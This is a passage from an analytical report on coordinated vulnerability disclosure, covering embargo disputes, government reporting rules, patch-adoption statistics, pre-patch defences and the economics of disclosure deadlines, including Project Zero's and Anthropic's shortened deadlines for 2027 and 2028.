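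Lorenc had some reason to worry. Calif's video was already circulating, and by the time a break-in was confirmed, someone would have been attacked. But this was a reason for the whole group to release earlier, and Chainguard acted alone. Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about whether Chainguard told the others promptly. By Adermann's count, close to 100 vendors were taking part, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that some distributors were still packaging the fix when the news leaked. Publishing at once would have left many of their users with no easy way to update. Notifying so many vendors had protected more people, but it had also made the release date depend on the slowest ones.

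Broadcom (2026), which also distributes PHP, said it held its packages until the Foundation published, then released the first of them less than an hour later. If that is typical, waiting for the Foundation delayed its customers by little more than the six hours. In the same post, Broadcom said it had privately released other patches that week to its "most critical digital infrastructure customers", apparently for software it maintains itself. The linux-distros rules forbid members to do this even with undocumented fixes, because a customer who has a patch can reverse-engineer it.

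The most important factor in these disputes is whether outsiders can examine the patch. Cloudflare's early patch in 2014 revealed almost nothing because nobody outside the company could read the code on its servers, whereas OpenBSD and Chainguard released their patches to the public. A rule that allowed private changes to live servers but forbade early distribution would permit the most useful early patching at the lowest risk, though it would also give large cloud companies another advantage over vendors whose customers run their own machines.

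Lorenc's account also casts doubt on giving people a vague warning instead of the details. Red Hat gave distributions such a warning about Heartbleed, withholding the details until they asked. Lorenc wrote that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the same flaw that night with its own tool, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. If he is right, naming the program may now be enough for a capable recipient to find the flaw.

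### Governments on the list

After Spectre, US senators asked why nobody had told their government. Manion thought the chip makers should have, but he recognised that a government is both a customer and a regulator, and that it is hard to tell one government and refuse another. Vendors could choose to tell governments they trust to keep the secret and use it only for defence. Some governments no longer leave this decision to vendors.

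China's reporting duty is the broadest. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually well before a patch exists. The same regulation forbids passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher therefore can't freely warn foreign companies that use the product, even though a case like Spectre requires such warnings. The argument for the reporting duty is that a government that hears early can protect its own networks and put pressure on slow vendors, which is much the same as the senators' complaint.

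In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program built into a huge number of products. Alibaba Cloud reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The engineer had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. The 48-hour duty applies to a product's maker, and Alibaba did not make Log4j, so Chinese companies probably learned from the penalty to report more than the rule's text requires.

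Western critics fear that China's intelligence services use the reports to attack others. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the regulation had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later traced a route by which reports could reach the Ministry of State Security. The evidence is circumstantial, since neither linked a particular report to a particular attack, but it is enough to make a foreign vendor hesitate to include a Chinese company in an embargo. That hesitation also harms Chinese users, because large cloud providers such as Alibaba are among the companies that early notice is meant to reach.

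The European Union's duty is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products once they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. They must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The response team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other member states, which can then warn operators who would otherwise hear nothing until the patch. Dozens of security experts objected to a draft of the act in a 2023 open letter, warning that many agencies would hold an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which would attract thieves and which some governments might use for spying.

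The final law lets a response team delay passing on a report for security reasons, which partly answers the objection. It matters more that the law covers only exploited flaws, because each flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker. A leak could still do great harm if it let criminals launch mass attacks using a flaw that a spy agency had been using carefully against a few targets. Manion knew of no leaks by US-CERT or its two sister organisations, which gives some reassurance about leaks but none about a government that deliberately uses the reports it receives.

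### OpenAI's plan

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described the two months of work behind it and proposed a standard way to handle such cases. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the plan in five stages. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it. Second, selected organisations get a head start, so that a distributor can adapt the fix to older versions or a security company can write filters that block attacks. Governments are told third, which for PHP included international partners and several US bodies, among them the cybersecurity agency CISA. Fourth, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators. Fifth, after publication, everyone helps to get the fix installed.

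Early access depends on how far an organisation protects others, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive details safe. The same criteria apply to similar organisations. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which may be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or a working exploit. The maintainers make the final decision.

This would have answered several complaints about the Spectre embargo. Nobody outside it knew the criteria, and governments and small hosts were told last. Under OpenAI's plan, governments are told before most operators, and small hosts at least have a chance of being told in the fourth stage. But the first two criteria still favour companies that protect many people, for the reason given by the inequality, and the plan leaves open how to weigh wide notice against the risk of leaks.

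Who is told early also depends heavily on the maintainers' ability to decide. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the long delay in fixing one of the flaws a "structural failure", caused partly by the security team's need for consensus. The team is now moving towards majority decisions. PHP had a foundation with paid staff. A project with a few volunteers would probably follow the advice of the AI company that had found the flaw and was offering to help, so in practice the company might choose who is told.

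Participants would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers exploited the flaw, the secret leaked, a public patch revealed it or the repair stalled. Lorenc and Adermann could both accept that rule and still disagree about 21 October, because the rule doesn't settle what counts as exploitation or whether one participant may act on its own judgement.

Most people who run websites were never candidates for early notice. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on the day of the PHP release. According to InfoQ, other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed.

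## How many systems are patched before attackers strike?

Before a patch can protect users, they have to hear about the flaw, find which of their machines have it, test the patch on a few, install it on the rest and often restart them. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists six stages for the vendor: triage, writing the patch, testing, review by partners such as mobile networks, delivery, and activation, which often means a restart. In an emergency, triage and writing the patch usually go quickly because everybody can see the problem is urgent. Testing and delivery slow most vendors down.

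Skipping the tests is risky. A bad update can stop a phone from working or even from receiving the next update, and then its owner has to take it back for repair. Silvanovich adds that people whose software gets worse after a security update are less likely to install later ones. Vendors therefore often send an update to a small share of users first and watch for problems. This limits the damage from a faulty patch, but most users have to wait for the fix while anyone who got it early can study it.

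### From cloud services to hospital scanners

Online services are the quickest to fix because the company running a service can patch it for all its customers at once, as the large cloud providers did with Meltdown.

Phones and browsers that update themselves are slower. Most of them check the vendor's server for updates at set intervals, so a patch can't reach everyone sooner than the interval allows. A vendor can instead push the update to all devices immediately, but this takes more infrastructure and can overload it. Even after the update arrives, the old version may keep running. Google describes restarting the browser as the last step in getting a fix to Chrome, and many people leave their browsers open for days.

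In businesses, technical staff usually decide when to install a patch. They may depend on old software that the patch could break, and their employer may allow restarts only on certain nights. They also have to know which systems the company has, which is hard when there are thousands of machines.

Embedded equipment, such as security cameras and hospital scanners, is the slowest to be patched, and some owners can only replace the device. Embedded equipment made up more than half of the machines that researchers found still vulnerable to Heartbleed 17 days after it became public.

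### Ordinary computers

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) is one of the largest studies of patching on ordinary computers. It used five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. The records showed which program files appeared on each computer and when. The researchers matched these files to versions with known flaws and worked out when a patched version replaced a vulnerable one, covering 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs.

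Patching half of the vulnerable computers took a median of 45 days. Security analysts took 18 days and software developers took 24, so knowledge helped. The differences between programs were much larger, as a selection of Nappa and colleagues' results shows. They grouped flaws that the same update fixed, and the days are medians for the groups that reached each level of patching.

| Program | Versions that updated automatically | Days to patch half | Days to patch 90% | Groups of flaws that reached 90% |
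|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 2.7% | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Microsoft Word | 37.4% | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 12.3% | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Adobe Flash | 14.9% | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| Wireshark | 0% | Not reached | Not reached | 0% |

Chrome, the only program in the study that had always updated itself, did best. In Firefox, 61% of the groups never reached 90%, and its time to 90% looks shorter than Chrome's only because the figure leaves those groups out. Automation doesn't explain everything, since Firefox had far fewer versions that updated automatically than Word did, yet reached half of its users faster.

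Nappa and colleagues' figure of 246 days for Chrome includes copies that people had installed and forgotten, which attackers can sometimes still reach. Earlier research counted only copies in use and found that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days. A forgotten browser is probably less dangerous than one used every day, so the true risk lies somewhere between the two figures.

Forgotten copies also come inside other products. Adobe Reader, for example, contained its own copy of the code that plays Flash files, so a user who had updated Flash could still have the flaw. For 80 flaws that two programs shared, the two patches came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118 days apart. During that time, attackers could use the first patch to learn how to exploit the second program.

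The researchers could date an exploit for 54 of the flaws. When the exploit appeared, the median share of computers with the patch was at most 14%. This is an upper bound because their databases often recorded an exploit only some time after attackers had begun to use it. For all but one of the exploits they saw in real attacks, more than half of the computers were still vulnerable at the time. However, these figures cover only flaws that someone chose to exploit, and most flaws are never attacked.

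The study did not cover servers, phones, embedded equipment or Windows itself. More than half of its computers were in the United States, and all had antivirus software. The records are also old. Several of the programs switched to silent updates during the study, and people probably get browser patches much faster now.

### Businesses in 2025

The best recent figures for businesses come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2025. Its patching figures cover only flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The share of breaches in Verizon's study that began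 with an exploited flaw also rose, from 20% to 31%.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that Qualys, which sells scanning software, supplied to Verizon. Each record is one flaw found at a customer, and Qualys tracked how many were still open in the weeks after CISA listed the flaw. After 28 days, 35% were open, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million, seemed unlikely ever to be closed.

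Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because the two figures measure different things. Verizon seems to count a flaw as closed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere, while Qualys counts each instance separately. If so, a typical machine gets its patch fairly soon, and the last few machines take weeks.

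Qualys's customers closed more flaw instances in 2025 than ever before, but the number it tracked had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 known-exploited flaws to fix, up from 11. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff or tools can close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The growth in the workload is plausible, but it doesn't prove that conclusion, because the figures don't show what a company could do with twice the staff.

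Qualys also found that in 2025 its customers patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed those flaws, 30% more than the year before but only 12.1% of the total. This is close to the 14% that Nappa and colleagues found, although the two studies covered different machines in different decades. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so the share patched before the first attack was probably lower. However, the scanner may have missed machines that updated themselves before it checked them, which would make the measured share too low.

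These surveys miss households and small firms that don't buy scanning software, as well as equipment that scanners can't inspect. The organisations they cover are probably better at patching than most. Even so, Tenable, another contributor to Verizon's report, found in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that nearly every category of product had known-exploited flaws still unpatched on more than half of the affected systems. All these data also predate the AI models of 2026, as Verizon (2026) pointed out when it released the report.

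### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency had kept an exploit for it for its own use, and reportedly warned Microsoft after realising the exploit had been stolen. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used it to spread between computers without anyone opening a file. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment, hitting more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

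Britain's National Health Service was among the victims. The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending, found that the attack disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In March and April, the health service's technology agency had told hospitals to install the patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available to them. But the health department had no formal way of checking whether hospitals had followed the advice.

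Some machines ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching for free in 2014. Microsoft had supplied a patch for this flaw only to customers who paid for extended support. It offered the patch to everyone the day after the attack began.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered that address, not knowing at first that the program would shut down if it got a response. Six weeks later, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread using the same exploit. It could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter others, including patched ones.

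WannaCry infected 200,000 computers, a tiny share of the more than one billion running Windows, so it does not support the claim sometimes made that nobody installs patches. Automatic updates had probably protected most home users by May. The attack did most harm in organisations that managed their own updates, where two months' notice did little good because nobody made sure the patches were installed.

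### How long attackers take

Attackers had two months after Microsoft's patch to prepare WannaCry, and for one of those months they had a finished exploit. Two months was a normal interval at the time. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, calculates that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) gives Mandiant's latest estimate as minus seven days, so exploitation now starts a week before the patch on average.

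The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most flaws are patched before attackers exploit them. If attackers exploit two of ten flaws 75 days before the patch and the other eight flaws 10 days after it, the average is minus seven days, but installing each patch within a week would still have been in time for eight of the ten. Zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, haven't become much more common. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The fall in Mandiant's average since 2023 therefore probably has another cause, such as faster exploitation after a patch is released or longer secret use before it.

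In 2008 a team from three American universities built a program that automatically generated exploits for five Microsoft products, using only the patches that Microsoft released. The team warned that releasing a patch gradually lets the first recipients attack everyone still waiting for it. The method needed specialists and didn't work on every patch.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois had OpenAI's GPT-4 try to exploit 15 known flaws in test systems. It exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. The sample was small, and the model worked from descriptions instead of patches. Still, the result shows how much a capable model gains from being told where to look, which a patch also reveals. GPT-4 is also very weak by 2026 standards.

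Project Zero changed its disclosure policy in November 2026. Since 2021, it had usually given users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Silvanovich now calls this extra time meaningless, and harmful when it makes people think the flaw is still secret.

Her "reasonable, though imperfect" model assumes that attackers need no time after a patch. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but her team is well placed to make it because it uses AI to look for flaws and now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The model is imperfect partly because attackers who can build an exploit may not bother to. They may ignore a flaw in a little-used program for months, but it would be reckless to plan on any delay for a flaw in something like PHP or Windows.

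When attackers need less time, far fewer machines are patched before they strike. Suppose patching halves the number of vulnerable machines every 45 days, the median that Nappa and colleagues found. If attackers need 63 days, 62% of machines have the patch when they strike. If they need five days, only 7% do, and if they need no time, none do. At Chrome's rate, which halves the number every 15 days, the first two figures rise to 95% and 21%, but there are still no patched machines if attackers need no time.

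Even if attackers can start as soon as a patch comes out, fast patching still helps a lot, because they don't reach every machine on the first day. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 45 days, the average machine stays vulnerable for about 65 days. If it halves every 15 days, the average falls to about 22. Real patching slows down over time, so the last machines take much longer than this. But if attackers can start at once, only a defence that is in place before the patch comes out can protect machines on the first day.

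### Switching features off and forcing updates

Sometimes a vendor can disable the faulty part of a program until a patch is ready. In January 2019 people discovered that a caller using Apple's Group FaceTime could listen through someone's phone before that person answered. Apple turned off group calls for everyone from its own servers and released the patch about ten days later. It could turn the calls off because the program already contained a feature flag, an instruction to check with a server whether to run a certain piece of code.

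Silvanovich explains that a vendor can test a program with each flag on and off before it ships, so using one in an emergency doesn't mean sending out untested code. Vendors can also send flag changes quickly because the message is tiny. Several vendors can switch off some of the components that decode sound and video in calls and use others instead. Attackers often target these components because an attack may not require the victim to click on anything.

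Meta has taken this further by putting two versions of its video-calling library in the same application. If the new version causes trouble, a flag returns users to the old one, so Meta can release updates after less testing. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could do the same with two unrelated libraries, so that if one had a flaw, it could switch users to the safe one. The vendor would have to do some of the testing and maintenance twice, and the flag would help only if someone had put it in the right place before the flaw was known.

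Google is also trying to shorten how long users wait for patches. According to a post in the Android Enterprise Community, Google's forum for business customers, Chrome is moving to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and is testing two security updates a week. Chrome is also developing a way to replace its background parts one at a time while the browser stays open. On Macs, it already restarts itself to finish an update when the user has closed all its windows.

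Forced updates reduce the number of people who can put off a patch, but they spread mistakes as efficiently as fixes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The update was a file for recognising attacks, not a patch, but it reached so many machines because CrowdStrike could update them all at once. A hospital that tests every update before installing it has a good reason to do so, even though the same habit left hospitals open to WannaCry.

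### Filtering attacks before the patch

A web application firewall examines requests sent to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Companies such as Cloudflare run these filters on their networks, so they can protect a site while its software is still vulnerable. The clearest test of this was React2Shell, a flaw found in December 2025 in React, a library that many websites use to build their pages. The flaw let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it one specially made request.

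According to the timeline in React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November, and Meta confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the React team had a fix and began working with hosting companies and other projects to check the fix and prepare temporary defences. The team released the patch and disclosed the flaw together on 3 December, four days after the report.

Cloudflare (2025) switched on its filter at 17:00 GMT on 2 December. The filter covered every customer whose traffic passed through the firewall, including those on free plans. Cloudflare saw no attempt to exploit the flaw before publication. Davidson wrote on *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a website about the flaw, that this early work gave vulnerable sites a meaningful benefit "from the very moment" the flaw became public. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud and Amazon also released filters.

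The attackers were quick. Amazon saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit the flaw on 3 December, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). In a broadcast, Cloudflare (2025) reported more than a billion attempts in the first 11 days, though counts like this include automated scans that had no chance of succeeding. By mid-December the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed damage at more than 60 organisations, which must be an undercount because many victims would not have noticed or told anyone.

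No one knows how many break-ins the filters prevented, and the filters were far from complete. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, a popular framework built on React, offered $50,000 for each new way to get past its filter. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 methods and used what it learned to block more than six million attack attempts. The React team and Cloudflare both told site owners to update immediately, whatever filter they had.

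Haste also caused damage. On 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) tried to catch more of these attacks by changing how its network reads incoming requests. For about 25 minutes, the change brought down sites that accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The outage was less harmful than a stolen database, but testing is supposed to catch this kind of error.

React2Shell is probably the best recent example of a short embargo used well. The companies spent the four days on defences that would protect both small and large customers before site owners did anything. Sites that didn't use one of these companies got nothing until the patch came out. The effort also relied on lucky personal connections. Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, brought in the other companies by contacting security chiefs he knew at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and he told CyberScoop that the industry needs a more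 lasting arrangement.

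## How long should an embargo last?

React's maintainers released a fix for React2Shell four days after the report, while some of those who had to defend against Spectre needed more than 216 days. No single deadline suits both flaws, but an economic model from 2008 helps explain what the right length depends on.

### What a deadline does to a vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, considered a public body, such as CERT/CC, that tells a vendor about a flaw and decides when to publish it. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more because it has to take engineers off other projects, but delay harms users because attackers may find the flaw before the patch is out, and they certainly know about it after publication.

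The vendor chooses the patch date τ that minimises its own costs,

C(τ) + λ·θ(τ, *T*).

Here C(τ) is the cost of having the patch ready by day τ, *T* is the day of publication, and θ(τ, *T*) is users' expected loss from attacks. The vendor bears only a share λ of that loss, through lost sales or a damaged reputation. The public body wants to minimise the cost to everyone, C(τ) + θ(τ, *T*).

Since λ is normally less than one, the vendor takes longer to patch than is best for everyone. Open Source Security (2026) describes the same incentive in practice. Companies have contracts and customers, so flaws cost them money, but the less severe a flaw is, the easier it is to put off the fix. The model's main result is that the public body should publish earlier than the vendor would like. Sometimes the vendor then releases its patch on the day of publication.

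The deadline works by increasing the vendor's expected loss from each day of delay. Suppose attackers who know about an unpatched flaw do one unit of harm a day, and the vendor bears a share λ of that harm. While the flaw is secret, the vendor's expected loss from another day's delay is λ times the chance that attackers have already found it. After publication they all know, so the loss is λ. If the chance before publication was 5%, publication makes the expected loss twenty times as large.

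The model is greatly simplified. It has one vendor and one flaw, the public body knows how much it would cost the vendor to release a patch faster, and attackers can act as soon as they read about the flaw. In the basic version, patch quality doesn't affect how many users install the patch.

### Why a shorter deadline can backfire

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the cost of patching quickly. Suppose the vendor bears a quarter of its users' losses, and having a patch ready in τ days costs it 900/τ units, so a 90-day patch costs 10 units and a 30-day patch costs 30. Attackers independently find the flaw at a rate of either 0.015 or 0.3 a month, the slow and fast rates used earlier for the survival of secrets. Exposure is the expected number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and users have no patch.

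| Deadline | Patch date, slow rediscovery | Days of exposure | Patch date, fast rediscovery | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 196 | 9 | Day 81 | 25 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 2 | Day 81 | 25 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 1 | Day 60 | 15 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 30 | Day 60 | 34 |

When others rediscover flaws quickly, a 90-day deadline has no effect, because fear of attackers already makes the vendor finish by day 81. A 60-day deadline helps, but a 30-day deadline is worse than none, because the vendor would rather miss it than pay to work faster. The patch still comes on day 60, after the flaw has been public for 30 days.

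A public body that counted the vendor's costs as well as the users' losses would choose a deadline of about 123 days with slow rediscovery and 60 with fast. So the model supports shorter embargoes now that AI finds flaws quickly, but it also sets a limit on how short. To make this vendor meet a 30-day deadline, the cost of speed would have to fall to a quarter, or the vendor would have to bear all of its users' losses. Exposure would then drop to about four days. (The limit is less sharp if harm mounts the longer a flaw has been public, because an early deadline then hurries the vendor a little.)

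Arora, Telang and Xu also extended the model in two ways. In the first, the vendor chooses the quality of its patch, and more users install a better one. A longer embargo does not always produce a better patch in this version. In the second, some users can protect themselves without a patch, which makes the best embargo shorter. But publication can then hurt the users who have no such protection, which is roughly what happened to React sites without a firewall.

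Users who don't install patches make it harder to decide how long an embargo should last. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models users who weigh the trouble of updating against the protection it gives, and a hacker who can learn about a flaw from the update. In this model, releasing the update is the best policy only if the hacker could have found flaws with little effort anyway. AI has made that condition much more likely to hold.

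There is also direct evidence that disclosure makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how fast vendors patched before and after disclosure. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release an outstanding patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. This supports the model's central mechanism reasonably well, although the study did not randomly assign flaws to early or late disclosure. The records are also old, and they do not show whether a vendor that can already patch in 60 days could do it in 30.

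### Measuring skill against luck

Patch speed alone is a poor way to judge a deadline, since a quick patch may still arrive after the attackers. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed looking at the order of six events in a flaw's life:

- the vendor learns of it
- a fix is ready
- users install the fix
- the public learns of the flaw
- an exploit becomes public
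- attacks begin

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* models vulnerability disclosure as six events. Only 70 of their 720 orderings are possible, mainly because a vendor has to know about a flaw before it can fix it, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist. The model also assumes that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public, and that the vendor learns what the public knows.

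CERT/CC lists twelve preferences about which of two events should come first, such as a fix being ready before attacks begin. The order listed above satisfies all twelve. Heartbleed satisfied eight or nine, depending on whether an exploit was public before the attacks began. OpenSSL knew about the bug first and had a fix ready when the bug was made public. The three preferences that certainly failed all involved installing the fix, because attacks began while many servers were still unpatched. Treating installation as a single event is crude, though, because some owners patch within hours and others never do.

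Some good outcomes happen by luck. To estimate how many, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* picks each next event at random from those still possible. A fix then comes before attacks in 37.5% of cases, but before publication in only 11.1%. CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* uses these baselines to calculate a score,

α = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

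A score of 1 means the good outcome always happened, and 0 means it happened as often as chance predicts. Suppose a vendor had a fix ready before attacks for seven of ten flaws, where chance predicts 37.5%. Its score is (0.7 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52. If it had only known about seven of the ten flaws before attacks, its score would be −0.2, because chance predicts 75% for that outcome.

CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the measure to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix before the public knew about 2,610 of them, and before anyone observed attacks on 2,655. By the formula, these results give scores of 0.965 and 0.977. (CERT/CC gives 0.969 and 0.986 for the whole period, but those are the raw shares, without the correction for chance.)

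The scores are high partly because attackers ignore most flaws. A vendor can take a year to fix a bug and still score well if nobody wants to exploit it. CERT/CC admits that its "skill" measure combines the effects of fast vendors, diligent users and rare adversaries, so a score of 0.977 does not prove that Microsoft's embargoes were the right length.

The measure is more useful for comparing vendors or periods, and the new deadlines will provide a test. A finder who publishes on a fixed day will sometimes publish before a fix exists, which lowers the score for having a fix before publication, but the score for having a fix before attacks should rise if the policy works. The score for having a fix before attacks matters more, and CERT/CC also singles out that outcome as the one it would want in most cases.

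### The deadlines for 2027 and 2028

Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the most prominent finders of security flaws, announced shorter disclosure deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. Under a policy Silvanovich calls "Full X", Project Zero publishes a flaw *X* days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. Anthropic kept a more flexible policy but cut its deadline for serious flaws sooner.

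| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |
| Extra time after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |
| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, as before |

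Both rely on the increase in rediscovery, and Anthropic adds that models can now help write fixes. In the 2008 model, these are separate variables. Faster rediscovery makes long secrecy less valuable, and easier patching makes short deadlines achievable. The effect of rediscovery is much better documented, because writing the patch was often not the slow part.

Project Zero also had a practical reason for setting a fixed date. Under the old policy, its staff often exchanged several messages with a vendor over whether a bug counted as fixed, which is impossible to sustain when the team finds several bugs a week. With a fixed date, software can do most of the administration. Silvanovich says the team will still track fixes and tell vendors about gaps in them, but whether a bug is fixed will no longer change the date.

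Project Zero no longer holds back details of a flaw once a patch is out, while Anthropic still waits 30 days. Anthropic's delay might stop a few attackers who lack good tools, but it should not make anyone slower to install the patch.

Deadlines also have to be believable, or vendors have little reason to hurry. Anthropic disclosed in November that it was still holding serious reports that had passed its own 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait in each case, but a vendor that noticed could reasonably expect more time in future, whereas Project Zero's fixed date is harder to bargain over.

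### Should serious flaws get less time?

Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws, while Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity. Silvanovich argues that attackers are as likely to find a minor information leak as a critical flaw, even though the critical flaw can do more harm. Vendors may reasonably leave minor flaws unfixed for a while, but she doesn't think this should affect when the public hears about them.

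Her premise is sound, but in the model the best date depends on how likely attackers are to know about the flaw and how much harm they do each day. A flaw that does ten times the harm justifies spending more on a faster patch, even if attackers are no more likely to find it. This supports Anthropic's distinction in principle. Project Zero loses little by ignoring the distinction, because it reports only flaws of substantial severity, and it avoids arguments with vendors over how to rate them.

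The curl project, whose data-transfer program is part of a great many products, made a third choice in October 2026. According to *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026), it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start. Anthropic's rule instead gives those flaws the longest embargo. But the 2008 model leaves out the burden of keeping a secret, which can be large for volunteers. Once that burden is included, a short embargo for severe flaws and none for minor ones is a sensible combination.

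### Flaws that nobody can fix in a month

Both policies leave room for flaws that take longer to fix. Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or when the fix requires a change to a technical standard that many products follow. Silvanovich has dropped most of Project Zero's special cases, but says the team will still grant rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

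The model supports this. When fixing a flaw quickly is very expensive, the vendor will miss a short deadline whatever the penalty, and publishing at the deadline only leaves its users exposed for longer. But an extension doesn't stop other people from finding the flaw. A power company that needs a year to update its equipment faces the same attackers as everyone else, so Silvanovich urges all vendors to plan for sudden disclosure and to prepare defences other than patches. The extra months are worth much more if the vendor uses them to give owners temporary protection.

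A deadline is also weaker for anyone who expects an exception. A chip maker that remembers Project Zero extending the Spectre deadline twice has less reason to start work quickly. It would help if the finder set a new fixed date at the beginning and published the reasons afterwards.

Anthropic's new deadlines also exclude flaws that its AI finds without human review, including those from OSS Scanner, its free service for checking open-source code. Zorz notes that the company has not said which deadline applies to them. The exclusion makes sense because a fixed date for unchecked reports would force maintainers to investigate false alarms in a hurry, but it may leave the fastest-growing source of reports with no clear limit on secrecy.

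### What vendors told Project Zero

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main concern was that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes, as happens in the example above to the vendor that needs 60 days but gets 30. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the team chose a gradual schedule.

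Some vendors also warned that a strict deadline would make them fix bugs reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others. The model includes only one software flaw, so it can't represent this problem, but it could easily arise under the published deadlines. From February 2027 until January 2028, a minor bug from Anthropic will come due after 45 days and a serious one from Project Zero after 60. If both reports arrive on the same day, a vendor that works by deadline will fix the minor bug first. More uniform deadlines would reduce this problem, but bugs from researchers who set no deadline would still be fixed last.

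The remaining warning was that vendors who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. In the model, such a vendor patches on day 60 whether the deadline is 30 days or 10. The gradual schedule addresses this, provided vendors use the year to make testing and delivery cheaper. Silvanovich describes the schedule as "challenging but realistic", but doesn't say how many vendors could meet a 30-day deadline now. That number would help most in judging whether the 2028 deadline is a good idea.

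### Volunteers and the cost of secrecy

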